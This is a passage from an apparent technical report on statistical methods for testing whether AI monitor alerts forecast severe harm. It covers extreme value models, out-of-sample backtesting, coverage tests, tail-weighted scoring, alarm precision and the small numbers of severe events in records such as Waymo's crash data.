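2. Among these, select the k periods with the highest indicator values. Bodik and Pasche suggest the cube root of the number of observations for k, or the square root if they suspect a strong hidden common cause. With 500 observations, k is about 8 or 22.
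3. Average the ranks of the outcomes that follow, counting every rank below the median as 0.
4. Calculate the same average over all the periods kept in step 1. This is the baseline.
5. Conclude that Γ is 1 if the estimate is closer to 1 than to the baseline.

To test the weaker claim, they resample the data in blocks, which preserves most of the dependence between neighbouring periods, and recalculate the difference between the estimate and the baseline for each resample. They reject the null hypothesis if the interval computed from these differences excludes zero.

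Setting low ranks to 0 matters in Case A. Without this step, if X = 1 counts as extreme, the average rank is 0.5 with or without the flag, just as the average loss is always 10. With low ranks set to 0, the flagged average is 0.40 and the baseline is 0.375. In Case B the flagged average is only 0.377, because a loss of 20 ranks barely higher than a loss of 13. The coefficient is therefore a poor tool for harms that are very rare and very large.

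Bodik and Pasche simulated networks of up to 20 series and measured how many links each method got wrong. Their method made fewer errors than two versions of a leading alternative, PCMCI, in every setting except small linear networks with normally distributed shocks. In a separate exercise with 500 observations, it got both directions of a link right in 81% of simulations. Raising the cutoff in step 3 from the median to the 0.7 quantile reduced this to 73%, so part of the method's power comes from outcomes that are bad but not severe.

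They also tested whether extreme rain at one Swiss weather station predicted high water at 68 river stations, and the reverse. Of the 136 tests, 134 gave the expected result. Most of the river records covered more than 50 years, and few AI systems will stay in use unchanged for that long. Some of the expected links come from shared weather, which is good enough for a flood warning but does not mean that rain in one valley causes floods in another.

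### Hidden common causes and an impossibility result

A hidden common cause can raise Γ above its baseline. Bodik and Pasche prove that it cannot raise Γ to 1 if the series are heavy-tailed and enough of the indicator's extremes originate in the indicator itself. If the indicator has no effect on the outcome, ordinary outcomes will follow many of those extremes and keep the average rank below 1.

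The conditions fail when the common cause has a heavier tail than the indicator's own shocks. Suppose alerts vary moderately from week to week, but a faulty model update occasionally raises both alerts and harm to extreme levels. Nearly every extreme alert count then comes from a faulty update, which also causes extreme harm. Gnecco and colleagues note that the coefficient can then equal 1 in both directions, even though neither variable causes the other.

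Bodik and Pasche prove a limit on tests of whether X helps predict Y once Z is known. If a test's false positive rate is at most 5% for every stationary process with continuous variables in which X does not help, then its chance of detecting that X helps is also at most 5% for a family of simple processes in which it does. This holds for any number of observations, and they prove a similar result for the hypothesis that Γ equals 1.

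Roughly, the difficulty is that Z could encode X in its distant decimal places. X would then add no information beyond Z, but the data would look almost exactly like data in which X matters. A test that guards against every such possibility can never show that X matters.

Useful tests therefore have to assume that some processes do not occur. Bodik and Pasche assume that if the indicator affects the outcome at all, the effect grows without limit as the indicator does. This may be false for AI monitors, because once alerts have led an operator to shut a system down, another thousand alerts add no danger. Logistic regression instead assumes that the log odds change linearly with the indicator. An analyst should say which assumption her conclusion depends on, because the data alone cannot justify all of them.

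### How far beyond the threshold

Counting exceedances treats a loss just above the threshold the same as a catastrophe. *Extreme value theory*, the branch of statistics that models the largest values in a sample, uses the sizes as well. For a wide class of distributions, the amounts by which losses exceed a high threshold u approximately follow a *generalised Pareto distribution*:

P(loss > u + y | loss > u) = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

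The scale σ sets the typical size of the excess y, and the shape ξ determines how quickly larger excesses become rarer. When ξ is 0, the formula becomes e^(−y/σ).

| Shape ξ | Average excess | Chance of an excess above 10σ |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0.83σ | 0 (the maximum is 5σ) |
| 0 | σ | 0.00005 |
| 0.25 | 1.33σ | 0.007 |
| 0.5 | 2σ | 0.028 |
| 1 | infinite | 0.091 |

Multiplying the formula by the chance of exceeding u gives the chance of any larger loss. The indicator can enter in three places. It can change the chance of an exceedance, as in the logistic regression, or it can change the scale or the shape:

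log σ = a + bX

ξ = c + dX

To test b or d, the analyst fits the model with and without that term and compares the likelihoods.

An indicator that changes the scale multiplies every excess by the same factor, while one that changes the shape matters more the larger the loss. The invented example below uses a threshold of $100,000 and gives the chance that a loss above the threshold exceeds it by at least the stated amount.

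| | Scale | Shape | Excess above $1 million | Excess above $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low indicator | $50,000 | 0.25 | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 6.8 million |
| High indicator, scale doubles | $100,000 | 0.25 | 1 in 150 | 1 in 457,000 |
| High indicator, shape doubles | $50,000 | 0.5 | 1 in 121 | 1 in 10,200 |

The two kinds of indicator look almost equally alarming at $1 million, but at $10 million the one that changes the shape is about 45 times as alarming as the other.

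The shape is hard to estimate. With 100 exceedances and a true shape of 0.25, a 95% confidence interval would run from about 0 to 0.5. Many analysts therefore assume a common shape and let the indicator affect only the scale. This makes the estimates more stable, but it excludes any effect of the indicator on the shape, which is the effect that matters most for catastrophes.

Choosing the threshold also involves a compromise, because it must be high enough for the formula to fit well but low enough to leave enough exceedances. Analysts commonly check the choice by raising the threshold gradually and seeing whether the estimated shape stays about the same. Exceedances that come from one persistent flaw are not independent, so analysts often keep only the worst loss in each cluster.

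In Case A the model works reasonably well. The average excess over 13 is 0.28 in unflagged weeks and 0.88 in flagged weeks, so the fitted scale is larger for flagged weeks. In Case B, about four out of five flagged exceedances are exactly 7 above the threshold, and no smooth curve fits them. If the record contains no loss of 20, the fitted curve will make such a loss look practically impossible. Extrapolation works when catastrophes are larger versions of recorded failures, but an agent misusing a password for the first time may be a different kind of failure. Researchers also extrapolate from elicitation probabilities, the chances that particular queries make a model misbehave. This method does not require a record of past losses.

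### When the variance or the mean is infinite

If the tail follows a power law with shape parameter ξ, the variance is infinite when ξ is 0.5 or more, and the mean is infinite when ξ is 1 or more. Any sample still has a finite mean and variance, but if the true value is infinite, the sample value does not settle down as data accumulate. When ξ is 1, the largest of 100 excesses is typically about 140 times the median excess, and the largest of 10,000 is about 14,000 times the median. A single new record can therefore be large compared with the sum of all earlier excesses.

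Many of the tests in earlier sections then fail. With infinite variance, the usual standard errors for a regression on the mean are meaningless, and the ordinary bootstrap does not fix them. Granger's original measure, the variance of the forecast error, may not exist either. Tests on volatility fail at lower values of ξ because they average squared errors, whose variance is infinite once ξ reaches 0.25. With an infinite mean, the expected loss is infinite, so an analyst cannot test whether the indicator raises it.

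Real losses have a limit, since a company cannot lose more than it has and an accident cannot kill more people than exist. The true mean is therefore finite. But if the limit is far above any recorded loss, the sample average behaves as if there were no limit.

Tests that use only ranks, quantiles or exceedances do not need a finite mean. For example, a logistic regression that predicts whether a loss exceeds a threshold gives the same result whether the worst loss was $1 million or $1 billion, provided both are above the threshold. Some of the simulations by Bodik and Pasche used shocks with no finite mean, and their method still did better than the alternatives. Taking logarithms also gives power-law losses a finite mean, but the test is then about the average logarithm, which may fall while the chance of a catastrophe rises.

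Generalised Pareto models remain usable too, and the estimated shape indicates which averages are meaningful.

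## Checking warnings on data they have not seen

An indicator can pass the tests described so far and still be worthless as a warning. Those tests estimate a relationship and judge it on the same record, so chance patterns in the record make the indicator look better than it is. If the analyst has tried many indicators, a few worthless ones will probably pass by chance.

Many published findings in finance have not held up when retested. Goyal, Welch and Zafirov (2024), in *A Comprehensive 2022 Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction*, re-examined 29 variables that other researchers had proposed for predicting stock market returns. Using data up to the end of 2021, they found that more than a third were no longer significant even in the data used to estimate them. Half of the rest forecast poorly on new data, and only a small number still did reasonably well. These variables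 predict average returns, whereas estimates of extreme outcomes rest on fewer observations and probably hold up no better.

A warning indicator can fail on new data even if the original finding was true. *In-Sample or Out-of-Sample Tests of Predictability* (Inoue and Kilian, 2002) showed that tests on the original data and tests on held-out data are equally reliable when nothing is predictable, provided the analyst uses the right critical values. A test on the full record also uses more data, so it can detect weaker effects. Testing on new data is still useful because the right critical value depends on how many indicators the analyst tried, which readers seldom know, and because operators need warnings to work in future weeks.

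### Forecasting each week from earlier data

The usual procedure puts the analyst in the position of someone who had to issue a forecast every week.

1. Fix the outcome, the horizon, the score and two models, one with the indicator and one without it. Use only an early part of the record for choices that require data.
2. In the first week after that part, estimate both models from what the forecaster knew at the time, leaving out incidents that nobody had yet disclosed.
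3. Forecast the next week with each model.
4. Move forward one week and repeat until the record ends.
5. Score both sets of forecasts against what happened.

The analyst can estimate the models using data from all earlier weeks or only from recent ones. Dropping old weeks helps if the developer has since changed the system, but it also discards some of the few severe outcomes.

*Reading the Room with AI* (2026) follows this procedure to test whether the Federal Reserve's policy deliberations help forecast the tail of US economic growth. The researchers chose their settings on 92 quarters ending in 2007, then tested the models on 70 quarters, from late 2008 to early 2026, that they had not used for any design choice. The test period includes the financial crisis and the pandemic, and they report the main results with and without the three worst pandemic quarters. Their benchmark has 123 predictors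 but only a few hundred quarters of data, so an ordinary quantile regression would fit past data closely but forecast poorly. To prevent this, they shrink the coefficients on the benchmark predictors. They do not shrink the coefficient on the new signal, so that shrinkage does not hide any predictive value it adds.

A test period is only good for one use, because an analyst who looks at the results, adjusts the forecasting model and tries again has begun fitting it to the test weeks. Registering forecasts before an AI model's release prevents this.

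### Comparing the two sets of forecasts

The natural score for a forecast of a high quantile is *quantile loss*, also called check loss, which quantile regression minimises. The analyst averages this loss over the test weeks for each model and chooses the model with the lower average.

In Case A, a forecaster who cannot see the flag always puts the 0.99 quantile at about 14.1. A forecaster who can see it puts the quantile at 12.3 in unflagged weeks and 14.7 in flagged weeks. About 85% of her improvement in score comes from the unflagged weeks, when she can safely lower her forecast. Much of the improvement in score from a good indicator therefore comes from identifying periods of low risk.

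The *Diebold–Mariano test* checks whether the difference in scores could be due to chance:

DM = √n × (average difference in score) / (standard deviation of the difference)

where n is the number of test weeks and the usual cutoff of 1.96 in either direction applies. If both forecasters in Case A knew the true quantiles, the test would need about 330 weeks for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. In Case B it would need about 50,000.

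Two complications are common. First, when forecasts look several weeks ahead, their errors overlap, and the standard deviation has to allow for that. Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse (2017), in *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples*, found that the estimated variance is then often negative in small samples, which leaves the analyst with no usable statistic. Second, one model is the other plus an indicator. If the indicator is useless, the two models' errors become identical as data accumulate, as *Out of Sample Predictability in Predictive Regressions with Many Predictor Candidates* (2023) explains. The difference and its standard deviation then both shrink towards zero, and the usual cutoff of 1.96 no longer applies. Corradi, Fosten and Gutknecht (2024), in *Predictive Ability Tests with Possibly Overlapping Models*, avoid this second problem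 by adding a small random disturbance to the top and bottom of the ratio, and their test works with different scores.

Economists have used forecasts of this kind to check warning indicators for recessions. Giglio, Kelly and Pruitt (2015), in *Systemic Risk and the Macroeconomy*, tested 19 published measures of stress in the US financial system. They first removed the part of industrial production that could be predicted from its past values, then forecast the lower quantiles of the remainder. Only a few measures worked on new data. The volatility of financial companies' shares did well in many versions of the test, while that of other companies' shares had little if any predictive power. Indexes that combined the measures did better than most individual measures. Nearly all the measures were more closely related to the 0.2 quantile than to the median, but the 0.2 quantile is not very extreme.

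Brownlees and Souza (2021), in *Backtesting global Growth-at-Risk*, found less favourable results for 24 countries. Quantile regressions that used financial conditions and other risk indicators forecast no better than GARCH models, and the standard GARCH model was if anything more accurate. The choice of baseline may explain part of the disagreement. Giglio and Kelly's team removed what past production predicted about the average, whereas a GARCH model also uses the past to predict the spread, so an indicator can beat the first baseline but not the second. The choice of indicator also matters. According to the literature summary in *Cross sectional dependence in growth at risk*, one study found that credit spreads gave little advance information, but borrowing outside the financial sector gave early signals of weak growth.

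An analyst testing monitor alerts should therefore include a baseline that forecasts the spread of harm from past harm.

### Counting exceedances

The forecast that scores best in the comparison can still be badly wrong about how often severe outcomes occur. Banks and their supervisors check for this error with *coverage tests*. Over 500 weeks, outcomes should exceed a correct 0.99 quantile about 5 times.

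Kupiec's test asks whether the number of exceedances N is too far from what the forecast implies. With T weeks and an intended exceedance rate p, the statistic is

LR = 2 × log { [(1 − N/T)^(T−N) × (N/T)^N] / [(1 − p)^(T−N) × p^N] }

and a value above 3.84 rejects the forecast at the 5% level. With 500 weeks and p = 0.01, any number from 2 to 9 passes. Zero or one exceedance fails because the forecast was probably too high. The test is weak with so few events. If outcomes really exceeded the forecast in 2% of weeks, twice the intended rate, it would still pass about 46% of the time.

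The timing of exceedances matters too. Five in consecutive weeks give a perfect Kupiec score, even though the forecaster failed to react after the first. Christoffersen's test also compares weeks that follow an exceedance with weeks that do not. A forecast passes if the combined statistic is below 5.99, and five exceedances in a row give about 37. But *Value-at-Risk and backtesting with the APARCH model* (2016) points out that the test looks back only one week. If the five exceedances fall in alternate weeks, the statistic is about 0.1 and the forecast passes.

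Engle and Manganelli's *dynamic quantile test* looks further back. In a common version, the analyst regresses each week's result on the previous four and on the forecast itself:

Hitₜ − p = b₀ + b₁(Hitₜ₋₁ − p) + … + b₄(Hitₜ₋₄ − p) + b₅qₜ + error

Hit is 1 in a week with an exceedance and 0 otherwise, and q is the forecast quantile. All six coefficients should be zero, and a statistic above 12.59 rejects this. In *Continuous Hidden Markov Models for Equity Returns* (2026), one model's forecasts of the worst 1% of share returns over 572 periods passed Christoffersen's test (p = 0.137) but failed this one (p = 0.017). Only about six exceedances should occur in that many periods, so neither p-value is strong evidence.

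A forecast meant to hold for years should be checked only with Kupiec's test. *Tail Risk Analysis for Financial Time Series* (2024) notes that exceedances of a fixed long-run quantile may cluster in a crisis even if the forecast is sound.

Passing a coverage test does not show that an indicator is useful. In Case A, the constant forecast of 14.1 ignores the flag, yet outcomes exceed it in exactly the intended 1% of weeks. If flags occur at random, the exceedances do not cluster, and the forecast passes all three tests. The analyst could detect this flaw by adding the flag to the dynamic quantile regression, because nearly all the exceedances fall in flagged weeks.

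### The forecaster's dilemma

Judging a warning system by disasters alone is misleading, even when nobody is being unfair. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) explains why and recounts the case of the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people. An Italian court convicted six scientists of manslaughter over the lack of a warning, and they later won their appeal.

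They simulated 10,000 outcomes and compared three forecasters. The first uses everything that can be known about the next outcome, and the second always forecasts the long-run average. The third adds 2.5 to the first one's forecast, which is 2.5 standard deviations of the outcomes.

| Forecaster | Mean squared error, all outcomes | Mean squared error, highest 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 0.67 | 2.12 |
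| Long-run average | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| Exaggerator | 6.96 | 1.61 |

The exaggerator's forecasts are by far the worst overall but the best on extreme outcomes. An extreme outcome is usually a moderately high expectation plus bad luck, and an honest forecaster cannot include the luck in her forecast. In this simulation, the best forecast before an outcome of 3 averages only 1. When only disasters are scored, the honest forecaster seems to have underestimated them, and someone who always predicts disaster faces no penalty for the times it did not come.

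The same thing happens with real data. Lerch and colleagues compared forecasts of US growth and inflation from 1985 to 2011 and found that a model with changing volatility did best over all quarters. When they considered only the quarters with the lowest growth, about 10% of the total, a simpler model with constant volatility looked best. For the quarters with the highest inflation, all four models seemed better at forecasting a year ahead than one quarter ahead, which makes little sense.

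The dilemma is worst when outcomes are hard to predict, as severe AI incidents surely are. Investigators who check only which monitors raised an alarm before a disaster will favour a monitor that raises one every week. Scoring monitors on every week, including those without a disaster, avoids this problem. It is also safe to group weeks by their forecast and check how many turned out severe. If a forecaster gave some weeks a 10% chance of severe harm, about 10% of those weeks should turn out severe.

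### Scores weighted towards the tail

An analyst who scores every week can still give extreme outcomes more weight if she weights the thresholds and not the outcomes. The *threshold-weighted continuous ranked probability score* does this for a forecast of the whole distribution:

score = ∫ w(z) × [F(z) − 1(y ≤ z)]² dz

F(z) is the forecast chance that the outcome is at most z, and 1(y ≤ z) is 1 if the outcome y was at most z and 0 otherwise. The weight w(z) can be 1 above a high threshold and 0 below it. Lower scores are better, and in the long run a forecaster can't improve her score by reporting anything other than her true beliefs. In the simulation above, this score restored the right order, with 0.018 for the best forecaster, 0.019 for the long-run average and 0.575 for the exaggerator.

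Checking warnings on unseen data can mislead when the record contains few extreme outcomes. Suppose that in flagged weeks of Case B, one forecaster gives the loss of 20 its true chance of 0.5%, while another thinks it impossible. With a threshold of 18, the first forecaster scores 0.00005 in every flagged week without such a loss, and the second scores a perfect 0. When the loss does occur, they score 1.98 and 2. The first forecaster's advantage in one week with the loss offsets their disadvantage over about 400 weeks without it. But a year of flagged weeks usually passes without the loss, and then the second forecaster gets the better score.

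In simulations with samples of 100, Lerch and colleagues found that when the true distribution had a heavy tail, the test increasingly favoured the forecast with the thinner, wrong tail as they raised the threshold. They also found that weighted scores generally added little power over ordinary ones. An analyst should therefore report both kinds of score, and be suspicious when a forecast scores better over a period without severe outcomes.

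Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, proved a more basic limit on any score that rewards honest forecasts of the whole distribution. Whatever the true distribution is, if heavier tails are possible, some forecast with a much heavier tail has an expected score arbitrarily close to that of the truth. An example is the true distribution with one part in a million of a very heavy-tailed distribution mixed in. However small the added part is, it determines the shape of the far tail and can even make the mean infinite, but it hardly changes the score. No amount of weighting fixes this, and no score exists for which the true shape parameter ξ is always the best answer.

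The result concerns the limit of the tail, which people rarely need to know. Brehmer and Strokorb suggest that analysts may instead use high quantiles or *expected shortfall*, the average loss beyond a quantile. Expected shortfall can be scored if it is scored together with the quantile.

*Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2024) offers a direct check of whether forecasts are right about both how often losses exceed a high threshold and by how much. If the weekly probabilities of a loss above $1 million add up to 6 over the test period, about 6 such losses should occur. The analyst then converts the amount by which each loss exceeds $1 million to its rank in the distribution forecast for that week, and the ranks should spread evenly between 0 and 1. *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (2025) stresses that forecasts can pass the standard calibration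 checks and still fail in the tail, and it adds a penalty for tail failures during training. The tail check still needs some losses above the threshold, and like coverage it does not measure whether an indicator adds information.

### Yes-or-no alarms

Operators often need an alarm rather than a distribution. The *hit rate* is the share of severe events that an alarm preceded. The *false alarm rate* is the share of weeks without a severe event in which the alarm went off. *Precision* is the share of alarms that a severe event followed.

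Suppose a severe event occurs in 1 of 200 weeks, the hit rate is 90% and the false alarm rate is 5%. Over 20,000 weeks of operation, perhaps across many systems, the expected numbers are:

| | Severe event | No severe event | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 90 | 995 | 1,085 |
| No alarm | 10 | 18,905 | 18,915 |
| Total | 100 | 19,900 | 20,000 |

Precision is 90 / 1,085, or about 8%. In general,

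precision = hb / [hb + f(1 − b)]

where h is the hit rate, f the false alarm rate and b the *base rate*, the share of weeks with a severe event. The alarm performs poorly only because severe events are rare. In a test set where half the weeks were severe, the same alarm would have a precision of 95%, so developers who test monitors on such sets should recalculate precision for the base rate in deployment. To reach 50% in deployment without losing hits, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.45%.

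An alarm can be informative even when 92% of its warnings are false. Here, the chance of a severe event is 8% in weeks with an alarm, compared with 0.5% across all weeks and about 0.05% in weeks without one.

*Lead time* is the interval between the alarm and the harm, and the range of lead times that counts as a hit should be fixed in advance. An alarm that comes too late for anyone to respond should not count. The range also needs an upper limit, because a longer window makes any alarm look more predictive. If an alarm goes off at random in 5% of weeks, 5% of severe events will have an alarm exactly one week before, but 46% will have at least one in the previous 12 weeks. A fair test compares the indicator with random alarms of the same frequency, using the same window.

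Successful responses also distort the record. If an operator shuts a system down after an alarm and prevents harm, the alarm looks false. Giglio and colleagues faced this problem because the Federal Reserve tended to cut interest rates sharply after financial stress rose. Their results therefore measure only the link that remained after policymakers had reacted. Operators of AI systems should at least log what they did after each alarm.

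How sensitive the alarm should be depends on the costs of its errors. If a missed event costs M and a false alarm costs A, the operator should act whenever the probability p of a severe event satisfies

pM > (1 − p)A, or equivalently p > A / (A + M).

Suppose a false alarm causes an unnecessary pause that costs $20,000. If a missed event costs $1 million, the cutoff is about 2%, and an alarm with 8% precision is well worth acting on. If a missed event costs only $100,000, the cutoff is about 17%, and the operator should ignore the same alarm. The table adds a stricter setting of the same monitor, with a hit rate of 60% and a false alarm rate of 0.5%. The table assumes that acting on a correct alarm prevents the harm at no extra cost.

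| Policy over 20,000 weeks | Precision | Total cost if a miss costs $1 million | Total cost if a miss costs $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never act | – | $100 million | $10 million |
| Act on strict alarm | 38% | $42 million | $6 million |
| Act on sensitive alarm | 8% | $30 million | $21 million |
| Act every week | 0.5% | $398 million | $398 million |

The sensitive setting is best when misses would do great harm, and the strict one is best otherwise. A developer who reports only one setting makes this choice for the user.

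Scores also involve such choices. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared three AI weather models with a leading physics-based one on record-breaking heat, cold and wind in 2022. For heat, the physics-based model missed 47% of records, and 65% of the records it predicted did not occur. Aurora, one of the AI models, missed 73% of records, but only 29% of those it predicted did not occur.

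Biegert and colleagues found that the physics-based model generally scored best when they counted only the occasions on which a record was broken. When they scored all occasions with a tail-weighted squared error, it scored worst at longer lead times. That score can penalise a false alarm three times as heavily as a comparable miss, and few people worried about a catastrophe would choose that weighting. The models' forecasts contained roughly the same amount of information about extremes, and differed mainly in how readily they predicted them.

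## How much data the tests need and what they assume

The number of severe events in the record limits what any test on severe outcomes can find, and adding other reports helps much less. A company with few severe failures can log millions of alerts and still know very little about what precedes those failures.

### Severe events matter more than reports

Suppose an indicator is high half the time and severe events are twice as frequent when it is high. If exposure is the same in both states and events occur independently, two-thirds of the events should fall in high periods, compared with half if the indicator is irrelevant. The standard test, described in *A more powerful test for comparing two Poisson means* (Krishnamoorthy and Thomson, 2004), uses the fact that the number of events in high periods follows a binomial distribution, given the total number of events. How that total divides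 between high and low periods contains all the information about the ratio of the two rates (*Frequentist Evaluation of Intervals Estimated for a Binomial Parameter*, 2009).

A two-sided 5% test rejects the null hypothesis when the share of events in high periods is more than 1.96 standard deviations from one half. For 80% power, the expected share of two-thirds has to lie another 0.84 standard deviations beyond that cutoff. With n events, this means

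2/3 − 1/2 = [1.96 × √(1/2 × 1/2) + 0.84 × √(2/3 × 1/3)] / √n

√n = (0.98 + 0.40) / 0.167 ≈ 8.26

so n is about 68. At one severe event a month, that takes nearly six years. The exact binomial test is slightly more demanding. With 68 events it rejects only if at least 43 fall on one side, which gives a power of about 77%.

The same calculation gives the number of severe events for other indicators.

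| Increase in the rate when the indicator is high | Indicator high half the time | Indicator high a tenth of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 194 | 424 |
| 2 times | 68 | 124 |
| 3 times | 29 | 40 |
| 5 times | 15 | 15 |

The last row is rough, because the normal approximation is poor for so few events.

The same arithmetic applies to medical trials. The trial-planning program *artbin* calculates that a trial needs 1,164 patients, about 87 of whom will have the event, to have a 90% chance of detecting a difference between risks of 10% and 5%. If both risks were half as large, the trial would need about 2,400 patients but still only about 91 events.

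Wang (2020), in *Logistic Regression for Massive Data with Rare Events*, proves a general version. When events are rare, the variance of the estimates is inversely proportional to the number of events, whatever the size of the full dataset. An analyst can therefore keep every severe week and only a random sample of the others, then correct the intercept by adding the logarithm of the share of other weeks kept. She loses almost no precision as long as the sample is much larger than the number of severe weeks. This saves a lot of work if someone has to read and code each week's records by hand. Copying the severe weeks to balance the data adds no information and can make the estimates worse. The theorem assumes that the number of events is itself large, so it gives little assurance for a dataset with only six severe weeks.

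Waymo's driverless cars had covered 271.3 million miles by the end of June 2026. The company's published rates imply about 180 crashes with any injury but only three with a serious injury or death. Average human drivers would have had about 58 serious crashes over the same distance. Three crashes are enough to show a large difference from human drivers, but far too few to find out what precedes Waymo's serious crashes. If an indicator were high for half the miles and all three crashes followed high readings, the standard test would give a p-value of 0.25. Krishnamoorthy and Thomson's more powerful test would give 0.088 for the same data.

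Other AI records are just as limited. The exposure-adjusted series that Abraham and colleagues built for driverless cars covers 48 months and contains about 39 incidents, most of them minor. Ten years of weekly data from Case B, with the indicator on half the time, contain 1.3 losses of size 20 on average and have a 27% chance of containing none. A two-sided test needs at least six such losses, all in flagged weeks, and six losses would take 46 years on average to occur.

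These figures assume that the indicator is the only variable in the model. *When Bayes goes bad* (2026) cites a rule of thumb of 10 to 20 events for each variable in a logistic regression, and up to 50 if the analyst also uses the data to select the variables. A model with three variables (the indicator, exposure and last week's severity) would then need 30 to 60 severe events, or up to 150 with selection. The paper adds that other factors matter, such as the total sample size.

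The events also have to be independent. Sidhu and colleagues say it is an open problem whether a failure that recurs across many deployments of a model counts as one incident or many. If one flaw harms ten customers in the same week, an analyst who counts ten events will be much too confident in the result.

### When no severe event has occurred

A clean record still puts an upper limit on the rate. If the chance of a severe event is π in each week, the chance of n clean weeks in a row is (1 − π)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of π at which that chance falls to 5%:

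π = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives this derivation for small medical studies, and drug safety researchers call the approximation the "rule of three". Srivastava (2026), which proposes the *R-BED* framework for evaluating deployed AI systems, calculates that 29 clean trials bound the rate below 10%, 299 below 1% and 2,995 below 0.1%. In Case B, a year with 52 clean flagged weeks gives an upper bound of 5.6%, eleven times the true chance.

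Waymo has had no confirmed serious-injury crash in three of its cities. The bounds below use the same rule and are in crashes per million miles.

| City | Million driverless miles | Upper bound | Human benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.045 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.35 | 0.22 |

The record in Los Angeles is strong evidence that serious crashes are rarer there than with human drivers. Atlanta's record is equally clean, but the distance driven there is still too short to rule out a rate above the human one. The high upper bound for Atlanta is therefore not a sign of danger.

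A bound based on zero recorded events is only as reliable as the search for harm. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a medical study with no adverse events to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked and how long they followed the patients. Waymo, for example, counts a crash as serious only if a police report confirms it, and labels cases without a report "unknown". A bound on the overall rate also doesn't show whether an indicator predicts severe outcomes, because there are no events to compare between high and low readings.

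### Ways to gain data

An analyst with too few severe events can pool records from several systems or firms. If 20 firms each have one severe event every 20 months, their pooled records will average one a month. Pooling assumes that the indicator has the same relationship with harm in every firm and that firms count the same things. Sidhu and colleagues warn that differences in definitions make incidents hard to compare.

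Pooling records from different firms can distort or even reverse a result. Suppose two firms each have 1,000 weeks of records. Firm A's monitor flags 80% of weeks, and 1% of the firm's weeks are severe. Firm B's monitor flags 20% of weeks, and 4% of the firm's weeks are severe. Within each firm, flagged and unflagged weeks are equally likely to be severe. But in the combined data, 1.6% of flagged weeks and 3.4% of unflagged weeks are severe, so the flag seems to mark safer weeks. Comparing each firm's flagged weeks with its own unflagged weeks before combining the comparisons avoids this error.

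A pooled average can also hide real differences. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* describes an analysis of about 50 million driverless miles that found a crash rate 68% below that of human drivers. The rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, although the Austin sample was small. Actuaries compromise by giving a firm's own record a weight of n / (n + k) and the pooled record the rest, where n is the amount of data from the firm and k is larger when firms resemble one another. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) applies this kind of weighting to insurance for driverless cars whose operating conditions change.

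Firms that refuse to share records could run the test themselves and share only the p-values. *Federated Epidemic Surveillance* (2023) uses the binomial test described above to detect surges in disease, where separate institutions also hold the data. If five firms each report a one-sided p-value of 0.1, Fisher's method combines them into a p-value of about 0.01. The method assumes that the results are independent, which is doubtful if all five firms use the same underlying model.

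Lowering the severity threshold immediately gives the analyst more events to test. Waymo's 180 injury crashes would be enough to detect an indicator that doubles their rate. But the analyst must then assume that whatever predicts the milder events also predicts the severe ones. This assumption holds in Case A, where six losses above 16 would take about 170 years to accumulate with the flag, but six above 13 would take only three or four years. It fails badly in Case B. With a threshold of 12, a severe week occurs about every 40 weeks, but the flag raises the chance of one by only about 21%, so the analyst would need more than 800 such weeks, or over 600 years of data. Counts of milder events also depend more on people's willingness to report them.

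Switching from monthly to weekly data roughly quadruples the number of rows but adds no disasters, so it helps less than it seems to. Weekly data does help if the indicator changes within the month, because the analyst can then see whether it was high just before the event. But neighbouring weeks resemble each other more than neighbouring months do, so the analyst has to model that dependence to avoid counting one failure that lasts three weeks as three failures.

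The last option is to use prior knowledge. A Bayesian analyst starts with a probability distribution for the unknown rate, or for the indicator's effect, and updates it with the data. If she is 95% sure that a high reading changes the rate by a factor between one quarter and four, and describes this belief with a normal distribution for the logarithm of the factor, it has about the same weight as eight severe events. If she bases this belief on data from another system, she is assuming that the two systems are alike.

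Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, warn that a complete prior distribution usually specifies more than anyone knows. For example, an engineer may be 90% confident that the weekly chance of failure is at most 0.001. If she represents this belief with an exponential distribution for convenience, she also implies that there is only a one-in-ten-billion probability that the chance exceeds 0.01. When the data contain few or no failures, this unintended assumption will dominate the result.

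Zhao and colleagues instead take only the partial belief and search for the least favourable distribution consistent with it. If the prior confidence is θ that the rate is at most ε, then after n clean weeks the confidence that it is at most some higher limit p is at least

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

With θ = 0.9, ε = 0.001 and p = 0.01, it takes 83 clean weeks to reach 95% confidence, compared with 299 under the rule for clean records. (The two kinds of "95% confidence" have different meanings, but people use both to make decisions.) With θ = 0.5, it takes 325 weeks. The saving therefore comes almost entirely from the engineer's initial confidence, which she has to justify with evidence such as tests of the safety mechanisms.

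### Systems that change

These calculations assume that the system and its use stay the same while events accumulate. If a developer replaces its model every six months and has one severe event a month, each version produces six events. Reaching 68 events would take about 11 versions, and by then events from the first few may be weak evidence about the current one.

Zhao and colleagues accept a constant failure rate as a first approximation if a simple, unchanging safety mechanism determines most of the risk. After a thorough retraining or a move to another country, they treat the old and new rates as different but related. Srivastava proposes recording which components each piece of evidence depends on. When one of those components changes, the evidence may need review, need a new test or become invalid, depending on the size of the change. The proposal is sensible, but nobody has tested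 whether it improves decisions, and it does not model how many small changes add up.

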